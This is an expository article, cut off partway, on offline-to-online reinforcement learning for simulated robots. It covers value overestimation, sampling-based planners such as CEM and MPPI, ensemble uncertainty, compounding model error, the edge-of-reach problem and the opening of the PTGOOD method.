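# Planning with a learned model to reach high-reward regions outside the offline data during reinforcement learning fine-tuning

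## Offline training, online fine-tuning and planning with a learned model

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns from rewards which actions to take. In the usual online form, the agent learns by acting and observing the results, often over a million steps or more. On a physical machine, those steps take time and cause breakages. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training on a fixed set of recordings, but the resulting policy often performs well below what the machine could do. Offline-to-online fine-tuning therefore adds a limited number of real steps after offline training. With so few steps, the choice of which unfamiliar actions to try matters a great deal. One way to choose them is to simulate candidates in a learned model of the environment before carrying any of them out.

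### States, actions and values

For example, the only recordings of a simulated two-legged robot might come from a controller that sent random commands to its motors. In them, the robot twitches, stumbles and falls, but never takes a clean stride.

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states (here the robot's joint angles and speeds) and $A$ is the set of actions (the torques at its motors). The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $R(s, a)$ might be the distance covered in that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in state $s$, and its return is the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount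 factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

A value function estimates future return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the Q-function $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. The two sides of one step must agree, which gives the Bellman equation:

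$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ measures how often a policy $\pi$ visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. For the random controller, it is large when the robot is tilting or on the ground and close to zero for a push-off in mid-stride. Such a push-off is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that the behaviour policy, which collected the data, would be unlikely to produce it.

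### Why offline training overvalues what the data lacks

Many algorithms learn a Q-function by moving $Q(s,a)$ toward the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. The offline data contain $r$ and $s'$ but not the result of every action $a'$, so the network extrapolates the values of untried actions.

Suppose three untried torques all have a true value of 10, and the network estimates 7, 10 and 13. The errors average zero, but the maximum is 13, and training copies that 13 into the value of the previous state, then into the one before that. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that in general, by Jensen's inequality, the expected maximum of unbiased estimates is at least as large as the true maximum, and that the errors may vary far more for state-action pairs that the dataset represents poorly.

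Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, on three kinds of recorded data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without letting it act. In one test, two agents learned from the same growing store of transitions, but only one of them controlled the robot. The agent that never acted did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from an expert. The agent soon drifted to actions the expert would not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. An agent that can act corrects such mistakes because it tries the overvalued torque, falls over, and lowers its estimate in the next update. An agent limited to a fixed dataset can't try the action, so its estimate stays wrong.

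A bigger dataset does not necessarily solve the problem either. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce an experiment in which returns rose and then collapsed as training continued, whether the dataset was small or large.

### The price of staying near the data

Most offline methods respond by keeping the policy near the recorded behaviour. Policy-constraint methods do so directly by maximising the estimated value subject to $D(\pi, \pi_b) \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures the difference between the learned policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. Pessimistic methods instead lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

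Both approaches make sense when the behaviour policy was good, but they suit the stumbling robot badly. If $D$ compares action probabilities, a policy kept close to random commands must itself be nearly random, as Levine and colleagues point out. A looser rule that permits any action in the data works better, because random commands cover many torques and the policy can choose the best one in each recorded state. But the recordings contain few states with the robot in mid-stride, and no constraint on actions can add the missing ones.

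Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, measured how much fine-tuning adds to offline training. They trained 16 candidate policies on each of 16 datasets of a million transitions, using four algorithms with four settings each. They scored policies on a scale where 0 is the value of a random policy and 100 is the best value any candidate reached with fine-tuning, chosen in hindsight. With a budget of 160,000 online steps, the best candidate without fine-tuning scored 45.1 on the random data from Walker, a two-legged robot. On the random Hopper data it scored 3.8, so nearly all of the attainable performance there came from new interaction.

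But fine-tuning can make a policy worse. On Walker data that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, the policy with the best offline estimate scored 22.7 before fine-tuning and 6.1 after fine-tuning with the whole budget.

### The fine-tuning problem

McInroe, Jelley and colleagues (2023), in *Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, state the task as a problem of data collection. The agent starts with an offline dataset $D_{\pi_b}$ from a behaviour policy $\pi_b$. It chooses a collection policy $\pi_o$, which gathers new transitions $D_{\pi_o}$ over a fixed number $N$ of environment steps. Training on the union of both sets yields a final policy $\pi_f$:

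$$\max_{\pi_o,\,\pi_f}\; J(\pi_f) \quad \text{with } \pi_f \text{ trained on } D_{\pi_b} \cup D_{\pi_o},\;\; |D_{\pi_o}| \le N$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. Only $\pi_f$ enters the objective, so a fall during collection matters only for the steps it uses up, and it may be useful if it shows where the robot's balance fails. Ignoring falls this way is reasonable in a simulator but doubtful for an expensive robot. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, do count the worst drop in performance during fine-tuning. They advise protecting the stronger starting point, whether that is the pretrained policy or the dataset. Their rule correctly predicted which type of fine-tuning would do better in 45 of 63 settings, and the result was the opposite of the prediction in 3.

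Budgets differ widely. McInroe and colleagues allow 50,000 steps, while *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a million. Bozkurt and colleagues also count evaluation steps toward the budget, and their method uses half of its steps to measure how good each policy has become. $N$ also affects how the old and new data mix. If the agent simply adds 50,000 new transitions to a million old ones, the new ones make up under 5% of the data even at the end. Several algorithms therefore draw half of every training batch from the old data and half from the new.

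### Two uses of a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a learned model usually consists of a transition function $\hat T(s' \mid s,a)$ and a reward predictor $\hat R(s,a)$. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this narrow sense of "world model" from broader ones. Fitting the model to the recorded transitions is ordinary supervised learning. Feeding its predictions back in as inputs produces a rollout.

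An agent can use rollouts from the learned model as synthetic training data for a model-free algorithm, which also learns from real transitions. Any error in the synthetic transitions then affects the weights of the policy and the value function.

Planning uses the model later, when the agent chooses an action. From its current real state, the agent simulates several courses of action and carries out the one that scores best. Model errors here lead to a poor choice of action, but the agent observes the result immediately in its next real state. An agent may use the model in both ways, and planning is particularly attractive during fine-tuning because it determines which real transition the agent collects next.

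### Planning by sampling

The simplest planner, random shooting, draws many action sequences at random, simulates each and keeps the best. For a robot with six motors and a horizon of 20 steps, each plan has 120 numbers, and random draws rarely produce a good plan. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, notes that the number of samples required grows exponentially with the input dimension.

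The cross-entropy method (CEM) improves on this by repeatedly narrowing the search. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, treat it as a general technique. For the walking robot it runs as follows:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Start from a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, with a mean and a variance for each motor at each future step.
3. Sample, say, 500 sequences from it.
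4. Simulate each sequence in the learned model and add up the predicted rewards.
5. Keep the 50 best sequences and set the mean and variance to theirs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a few times.
7. Execute only the first action of the resulting plan, observe the real next state and plan again.

The last step, replanning, makes this model predictive control. Prediction errors grow along a rollout, so the later actions in a plan depend on the least reliable states. Replanning replaces each predicted state with a measured one. The planner can shift the old plan forward by one step and use it as the new starting mean. *Deep Model Predictive Variable Impedance Control* (2022) describes this form of CEM and adds that a planner can account for safety by sorting samples by how well they satisfy constraints.

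Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) keeps all the samples and weights them. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) developed it with a graphics processor simulating trajectories in parallel. In the compact form that *Sampling at Scale* (2026) gives, the planner holds a nominal sequence $u$, adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon^{(k)}$ to make the $k$-th of $K$ candidates, and computes each candidate's cost $J^{(k)}$, which here is its predicted return with the sign reversed. Then it updates:

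$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-\alpha J^{(k)})}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} \exp(-\alpha J^{(r)})}, \qquad u_t \leftarrow u_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \epsilon_t^{(k)}$$

Three candidates with predicted returns of 10, 9 and 6 get weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 when $\alpha = 1$. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 puts over 99% of the weight on the best one. CEM that keeps the top two candidates would weight them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (2026) places the two methods in one family whose members differ in their trajectory distributions and update rules.

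In Honda's derivation, MPPI approximates a distribution proportional to $\exp(-J/\lambda)\,p(u)$, where $\lambda$ is a temperature (the inverse of $\alpha$) and $p(u)$ is a prior over action sequences. A sequence is therefore likely only if it has a low cost and a fair probability under the prior. This matters for exploration because, if the prior comes from a policy trained on stumbling, the planner will seldom sample a full stride, even if the model predicts a low cost for it.

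A short horizon hides the long-term consequences of a plan, so many planners add the estimated value of its last state:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i \hat R(s_i, a_i) + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H)$$

Estimating the value of the last planned state brings the overvaluation problem back into planning, since that state may lie far from the data. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested MPPI on new tasks with a model trained offline, without fine-tuning. Longer horizons helped, and so did a deliberately conservative estimate of that value, which helped most when the horizon was short.

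These planners are still largely hand-designed. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a network to improve plans directly. It matched or beat existing planners and used a thousandth as many model rollouts as CEM, the strongest alternative.

### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

A single network makes a prediction for any input, including torques absent from its training data. A common way to find where predictions are unreliable is to train several networks and compare them. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. Near the data the networks agree because the same evidence constrains them all. Far from the data they extrapolate differently.

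The disagreement between the networks estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrives. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. Suppose the robot walks on a floor with patches of ice. After thousands of steps on the ice, all five networks may predict the same average speed and the same wide spread around it, and more steps will not narrow the spread. For a lunge the robot has never tried, the networks might predict average speeds of 0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1, and the agent would learn a good deal from trying it once.

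In the design of Chua and colleagues each network outputs a mean $\mu_b$ and a variance $\sigma_b^2$, so the total variance of a prediction splits in two:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \sigma_b^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\mu_b - \bar\mu)^2$$

Here $B$ is the number of networks and $\bar\mu$ is the average of their means. The left term is aleatoric uncertainty and the right term is epistemic uncertainty. An agent that explored wherever the total was large would keep returning to the ice, where it has nothing left to learn. The split is imperfect in practice. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's own variance takes arbitrary values on OOD inputs. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that ensemble estimates typically contain both kinds of uncertainty, although even a biased estimate helps exploration. Five networks trained on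 similar data can also make the same wrong prediction.

Chua and colleagues planned with CEM and averaged the predicted reward over 20 simulated particles, each passed through networks of the ensemble. The agent learned online from scratch, starting with one trial of random control, and on a simulated running robot it needed an eighth as much data as a strong model-free method. The ensemble improved the predictions, but the planner gave no bonus or penalty for disagreement among its networks. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) uses a variant of CEM with a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, summed over the horizon, and a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty.

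### Seek, avoid or ignore

Write a plan's score as its predicted return plus $\beta$ times the ensemble's disagreement along it. Three made-up plans for the stumbling robot show how much depends on the sign of $\beta$:

| Plan | Predicted return | Disagreement | Score, β = −1 | Score, β = 0 | Score, β = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 8 | 0.5 | **7.5** | 8 | 8.5 |
| Lunge | 12 | 6 | 6 | **12** | 18 |
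| Leap | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | **19** |

Each setting leads to a different plan. Even a setting of zero biases the choice, because a search for the highest predicted return tends to find action sequences whose return the model overestimates, just as taking the maximum over Q-values tends to select overestimated actions. During fine-tuning, a failed lunge uses a few steps and may end in a fall, but it produces a real transition that corrects the model. The model's prediction for the shuffle is probably accurate, but the shuffle adds transitions much like the ones already in the dataset.

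## How model errors grow when a plan leaves the data

A planner that ignores uncertainty picks the stumbling robot's lunge over its shuffle because the learned model predicts a return of 12 for the lunge. That prediction may be far too high, for three reasons. Small prediction errors grow as each predicted state is used to predict the next. The search favours plans whose return the model happens to overestimate. The value function may have learned nothing about the state in which the plan ends. These problems also affect plans that stay close to the data, but much less.

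### Compounding error

Suppose the planner simulates a fixed sequence of actions from a known state. Call the real dynamics $f$, the learned model $\hat f$, and the distance between the predicted and the real state after $h$ steps $e_h$. The next step adds to this distance in two ways. Even from the correct state, the model makes a fresh error of up to $\epsilon$. It also starts from a slightly wrong state, and one step can stretch that difference by a factor of up to $K$. So

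$$e_{h+1} \le K e_h + \epsilon$$

The rollout starts from a measured state, so $e_0 = 0$. The error is at most $\epsilon$ after one step, $\epsilon + K\epsilon$ after two, and after $h$ steps

$$e_h \le \epsilon\,(1 + K + \dots + K^{h-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{K^h - 1}{K - 1}$$

where the last form requires $K \neq 1$. Mathematicians call $K$ a Lipschitz constant. Here is the limit for a one-step error of 0.01, in units where the predicted quantity normally ranges from 0 to 1:

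| Steps | K = 0.8 | K = 1 | K = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.87 |

With $K = 1.2$, a model that is accurate to 1% for one step may be useless after 20 steps. $K$ is above 1 when a robot is tipping over, because a small difference in tilt grows into a large one. Once the robot lies on the floor, differences tend to die out.

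Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same formula for random environments. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their $K$ is the smaller of the model's constant and the real environment's, so a smooth model limits the growth even when the environment is not smooth. The bound is exact for deterministic linear systems, so it cannot be tightened in general without further assumptions.

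The theorem requires the one-step error to stay below $\epsilon$ for every state and action, but a developer can measure it only on recorded transitions, which don't include actions the behaviour policy never took. Suppose the error is 0.01 for the first five steps of a plan and 0.05 for the next five, after the plan has left the data. With $K = 1.2$, the limit on the accumulated error after ten steps is 0.56, compared with 0.26 if the one-step error had stayed at 0.01. About two thirds of the 0.56 comes from errors made in the last five steps.

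One remedy is to call the model less often. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) trained models that take a sequence of actions and predict only the state at its end. They compared sequences of 1, 5, 10 and 25 actions on a simulated puzzle task. Over 100 steps, the one-step model's errors diverged, and longer sequences reduced the errors substantially. In the formula above, a ten-step prediction still multiplies earlier errors by $K^{10}$, but it adds one new error instead of ten. At $K = 1.2$, ten one-step predictions can be off by 0.26, so a ten-step model has the lower error limit whenever its single prediction is off by less than that.

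Park and colleagues' method, MAC, trains offline and does not plan when it acts. With rollouts of 100 steps, it scored 99 on a long puzzle task where no earlier model-based method scored above 1. But it scored 0 on a task in which a simulated humanoid must cross a giant maze, where a model-free method scored 82. Park and colleagues attribute this failure to contact with the ground, where the dynamics change abruptly. A tiny difference in height decides whether a foot lands or misses, which makes $K$ enormous. Their evidence also comes from states and actions near the offline data, because they measured errors along recorded trajectories and MAC chooses only among actions sampled from an imitation of the behaviour policy.

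### Fixed rollout lengths

For several years the usual response to compounding error was to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard analysis and an algorithm, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). MBPO learns online from scratch. It stores real transitions, trains an ensemble of models on them, and starts many $k$-step rollouts from the stored states. It then trains a policy on the predicted transitions with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm.

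Janner and colleagues bound how far the policy's real return can fall below the return that these branched rollouts predict. Apart from a term that does not depend on $k$, the gap is at most

$$2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on the states of the policy that collected the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the difference between that policy and the new one. One more rollout step shrinks the first term by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and increases the second by at least twice as much, $(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. If the bound is taken literally, the best rollout length is therefore zero, meaning the agent should not use the model.

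The pessimism comes from the $2\epsilon_\pi$ in the second term, which assumes that the model is useless wherever the new policy departs from the old one. Janner and colleagues measured the error and found that it rose as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data. If a measured error $\epsilon_{m'}$ replaces $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$, one more step helps as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$. With a discount of 0.99, a policy difference of 0.1 and a model error of 0.08, the best length is 23 steps. If the model error exceeds 0.1, the best length is again zero.

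In the MBPO experiments on the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet these produced worse policies than short ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million.

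A single $k$ treats all states alike, but a model may predict the robot's slow collapse correctly for 50 steps and a push-off for only two. Current methods therefore tend to end each rollout when the ensemble's disagreement becomes too large. This section describes the other problems before those methods, because a strict cutoff makes one of the problems worse.

### The best-looking plan

Compounding error makes predictions worse in no particular direction. Selection makes them too high. Suppose a planner scores $N$ plans that would all earn the same real return $S$, and that each score contains an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average score is correct, but the planner keeps the highest, whose expected value is

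$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat S_i\big] = S + c_N\,\sigma$$

The factor $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard Gaussian draws. It is about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.7 for 200 and 3.0 for 500. If $\sigma$ is 2, the plan chosen from 200 looks about 5.5 better than it is.

In a real search, plans differ in their true returns. When those returns vary as much as the model's errors do, about half of the top-scoring plan's predicted advantage over the average plan is real. The model then overestimates the top-scoring plan out of 200 more than the top-scoring plan out of 10, but the one out of 200 is also better on average, so more samples still help.

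They stop helping when the errors are larger for some plans than for others, as happens outside the data. In this made-up case the planner samples equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar plans:

| | Familiar plans | Unfamiliar plans |
|---|---|---|
| Real return | 10 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.5 | 3 |
| Expected best score among 10 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Expected best score among 200 | 11.4 | 14.2 |

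With 10 plans of each kind, the planner picks an unfamiliar plan a little under half of the time, and the average real return is about 8. With 200 of each, it picks an unfamiliar plan almost every time, and the return drops to 6, because the larger search is much more likely to find errors in the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that an agent may exploit model errors more as it plans more inside a flawed model, which researchers call model exploitation.

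Real planners can overestimate returns by less or more than this calculation suggests. Similar action sequences share much of their error, so 200 sampled plans may amount to far fewer independent ones, which reduces the overestimate. The cross-entropy method can increase it, because it refits its distribution to the best-scoring plans and samples again, so a region that the model overestimates gets more samples in each round.

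Janner and colleagues looked for model exploitation in MBPO and found little. On Hopper, the model's predicted returns for the trained policy closely tracked the real ones, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the return. They attribute this to short rollouts. MBPO also kept collecting data with its latest policy, so the model's training data included the states the policy was moving toward. An agent that trains once on recordings of a stumbling robot and then searches for a full stride has neither protection.

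Trying the plan corrects the model, just as trying an overvalued action corrects its value estimate. The robot falls, and after retraining, the lunge scores lower. An offline agent keeps the same model, so even if it replans at every step, it overestimates the lunge whenever the robot is in that position.

Online training corrects only some of these errors. The agent needs at least one real trial to correct each overestimated region, which matters when training is limited to 50,000 steps. The planner never chooses plans that the model underestimates, so the agent does not try them and their scores stay too low. Training on data the planner collects can also leave errors in the value function uncorrected, as Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *TD-M(PC)²* for the planning algorithm TD-MPC2.

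### Rollouts that end in untrained states

Keeping rollouts short limits compounding error, but it has a drawback that went unnoticed for some years. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found it by giving offline algorithms a perfect model. These algorithms train a policy on short rollouts that start from recorded states, much as MBPO does, and subtract a penalty wherever the ensemble disagrees. When the real simulator replaced the learned model, they all collapsed in most environments, though they should have improved if model error were their only problem.

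| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, mediocre and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

MOBILE was the strongest of the penalty methods. Its result with a perfect model applies to all of them, because without model error their penalties are zero and they become the same algorithm. The collapse was mild or absent only in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as a remedy.

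The cause lies in the states where rollouts stop. For example, if a robot moves along a line by at most one metre per step, and five-step rollouts start from recorded positions between 0 and 10 metres, the robot can reach at most 14 metres after four steps. Positions beyond 14 metres, up to 15, can therefore only be the last state of a rollout. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it in the final step but no policy can reach it earlier.

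A transition $(s, a, r, s')$ moves the value at $s$ toward a target that uses the value at $s'$. An edge-of-reach state appears in the training data only as $s'$, so its value is used in targets but never updated, and it remains whatever the network extrapolated. Some of these values are too high by chance. The policy learns to steer toward those states, and the overestimates spread backward through the preceding states. Model-free offline training has the same overvaluation problem with untrained actions.

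Sims and colleagues tested this explanation on failed runs and on a toy problem. In the failed runs, the estimated values exploded, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. Rewards would have had to be around $10^8$ to account for such values, so an over-optimistic model could not be the cause. In the toy problem, a point moves in a plane with known dynamics, and each episode lasts 30 steps. When they trained on 10-step rollouts, returns rose at first and then collapsed, and the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The problem disappeared when they inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training.

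RAVL trains several Q-functions and uses their lowest estimate as the target. The estimates differ most at edge-of-reach states, so this lowers the target most there. Sims and colleagues argue that earlier penalties on model uncertainty worked largely by accident, because the ensemble of dynamics models also disagrees most far from the data, where edge-of-reach states tend to lie. This conclusion may apply only to their benchmark, where they note that the learned models of the simulated robots are very accurate. A problem with harder dynamics could suffer from both model errors and value errors at edge-of-reach states.

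Their experiments involve no planning or fine-tuning. A planner that scores the last state of a plan with $\hat V$ may also rely on an untrained value. The planner doesn't copy that value back into the network, so the error cannot compound as it did in the toy problem, but it can still determine which plan the planner chooses.

### The H-step bound

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, combined model error and value error in one guarantee. Their method, LOOP, plans $H$ steps ahead with a learned model and adds a terminal value from a model-free algorithm. If $J^*$ is the return of the best possible policy and $J^{\pi_H}$ that of the planner, then

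$$J^* - J^{\pi_H} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H\epsilon_v\right]$$

$$C = \epsilon_m R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t \;+\; \gamma^H H\,\epsilon_m V_{\max}$$

Here $\epsilon_v$ is the largest error of the value function, and $\epsilon_p$ is the amount by which the search falls short of the best plan. The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the largest total variation distance, at any state and action, between the predicted and the real distribution of next states. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The sum in $C$ reflects how model errors compound. After $t$ steps, the probability that the simulated path has diverged from the real one is at most $t\epsilon_m$. Once it has diverged, the prediction may be wrong by as much as $R_{\max}$ in reward at each step and $V_{\max}$ in value at the end.

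Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $V_{\max} = 100$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.01$. At $H = 3$ the sum is 2.95 and the last part of $C$ is $0.970 \times 3 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 2.91$, so $C$ comes to 2.94. The other horizons follow in the same way:

| | H = 1 | H = 3 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.99 | 2.94 | 9.47 |
| 2 / (1 − γ^H) | 200 | 67.3 | 20.9 |
| Possible loss from model error | 198 | 198 | 198 |
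| Possible loss per unit of value error | 198 | 65 | 19 |

The model-error row is constant because $V_{\max}$ equals $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ here, so the horizon cancels and the limit on the loss is $2\gamma\epsilon_m R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. Returns in this problem lie between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100 and a limit of 198 rules out nothing. Even with a perfect value function and a perfect search, guaranteeing a return within 10 of the best would require a model error below about 0.0005 at every state and action.

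Total variation is also a harsh measure for a robot, because a model that places the robot's foot a millimetre off could count as completely wrong. Asadi and colleagues give an example in which the real environment shifts the state by one constant and the model shifts it by a slightly different one. The total variation distance is 1, the maximum, however close the two constants are, because the possible outcomes never coincide.

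The bound gives no reason to expect that a planner with a model error of 0.01 will do badly. It also can't be used to choose the horizon, because with these numbers the part due to model error is the same for every $H$. It does show that the model error and the value error add instead of multiplying, and that a longer plan relies less on the value function. An error of 1 in the values could lower the return by up to 65 with a three-step plan and 19 with a ten-step plan. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that planning should help when the value function is less accurate than the model, which they expect with little data, and their experiments supported this.

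Lin and colleagues restate the bound but measure the value error against the real value of the current policy, since that is what such algorithms estimate. This multiplies the value term by about 20,000 at the same discount, so the possible loss per unit of value error is about 1.3 million at $H = 3$ and 375,000 at $H = 10$.

Both versions use the maximum error over all states and actions, including those missing from the data. An agent cannot estimate that maximum before trying some of the missing ones, which is a more basic obstacle for a plan that leaves the data.

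### Stopping when uncertainty is high

An ensemble can at least flag individual predictions that are probably unreliable. The usual rollout picks one of the ensemble's networks at random at each step, so disagreement between the networks enters the trajectory as if it were real randomness, and the predicted states spread too widely. Infoprop, introduced in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025), estimates which part of the spread comes from the environment and propagates only that part. It also ends a rollout when the information lost in a single step exceeds one limit or the total lost so far exceeds another. The second limit stops rollouts in which each step is only slightly doubtful but the losses add up. In online training on simulated robots, Infoprop kept rollouts accurate for much longer and matched or beat the best comparable methods.

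*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a policy trained with MBPO and makes it more robust by simulating unfavourable outcomes, which pushes the rollouts outside the data. The method stops a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold. Without the threshold, the new policy performed worse than the original MBPO policy.

The right threshold is less obvious. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained offline without penalizing uncertainty and removed the fixed limit on rollout length. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, stops a rollout only when disagreement exceeds the highest level in the dataset. Long rollouts typically ran for 64 to 512 steps, and the average score over twelve standard robot datasets was 80.1. A stricter threshold, at the 90th percentile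 of disagreement in the dataset, shortened the rollouts and cut the average to 22.5.

The edge-of-reach result explains much of this. Nearly all of a short rollout's estimated return comes from the value estimate at its last state, and that estimate may be badly wrong. At a discount of 0.99, it has a weight of 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. The strict runs failed with severely overestimated values, as expected under this explanation. Long rollouts were possible only because Ni and colleagues also changed the model. They used 100 networks instead of the more usual five, and normalised the signals inside each network to limit how much the state could change in a single step. In one test without the normalisation, the predicted states began to diverge after about ten steps.

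Long rollouts did not work well on every dataset. On Hopper data from a mediocre policy, NEUBAY scored 54.2, and adding a penalty on uncertain predictions raised the score to 105.8. On a group of maze tasks, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based competitor.

Disagreement can also be used to set how far a model is unrolled during its training. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained a model on six million recorded transitions from a simulated four-legged robot and stopped each training rollout when the ensemble disagreed too much. Rollouts grew longer as the model improved. Compared with a fixed length of 32 steps, this used 72% fewer rollout steps in training and reduced the error over 160 steps from 0.429 to 0.389. A fixed length of 8 steps gave a slightly lower error than the adaptive method over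 32 steps (0.274 against 0.288) but a higher one over 160 (0.458). They also trained a policy in the resulting model, but only in simulation and with a penalty on uncertainty.

None of these thresholds transfers directly to a planner that can take real steps in the environment. NEUBAY's cutoff, the highest disagreement in the dataset, would end the simulated lunge almost at once, because the recordings contain nothing like it. The planner would then have to discard the lunge or score it by the estimated value of the state where the rollout stopped, and the value function has probably not been trained on that state. Discarding the lunge is sensible offline, but an agent that always discards such plans during fine-tuning will keep collecting shuffles.

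## PTGOOD: planning toward actions the dataset does not contain

McInroe and colleagues released PTGOOD (planning to go out of distribution) in October 2023 and published it at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024. Its planner favors unfamiliar plans instead of discarding them.

PTGOOD aims to collect transitions that meet two criteria. They should not be redundant with the offline dataset, because more of the same data adds no information. They should also have relatively high reward, because the agent cannot explore everything in 50,000 steps and should concentrate on the states that a good policy would pass through. A robot thrashing on its back, for example, could keep producing transitions that are new but have low reward.

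PTGOOD is an addition to an existing model-based agent, here MBPO with soft actor-critic. A full run goes as follows:

1. Train seven dynamics models, the Q-functions and the policy on the offline dataset until they converge, with no policy constraint and no pessimism.
2. Fit a measure of unfamiliarity, the rate, to the state-action pairs in the dataset.
3. At each of 50,000 real steps, plan, execute one action and store the transition.
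4. Every 250 or 1,000 steps, depending on the task, retrain the dynamics models and generate new synthetic rollouts of 3 or 5 steps.
5. Between real steps, keep updating the policy and the Q-functions on batches that draw equally from the offline data, the new real data and the synthetic data.

The transitions keep the task's original reward. The rate influences which transitions the agent collects, but it is not part of the values the Q-functions learn to predict.

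### Measuring unfamiliarity

The planner uses a score that is low for state-action pairs resembling the dataset and high for others. McInroe and colleagues compute this score by compressing each pair into a short representation and checking how common that representation is in the dataset.

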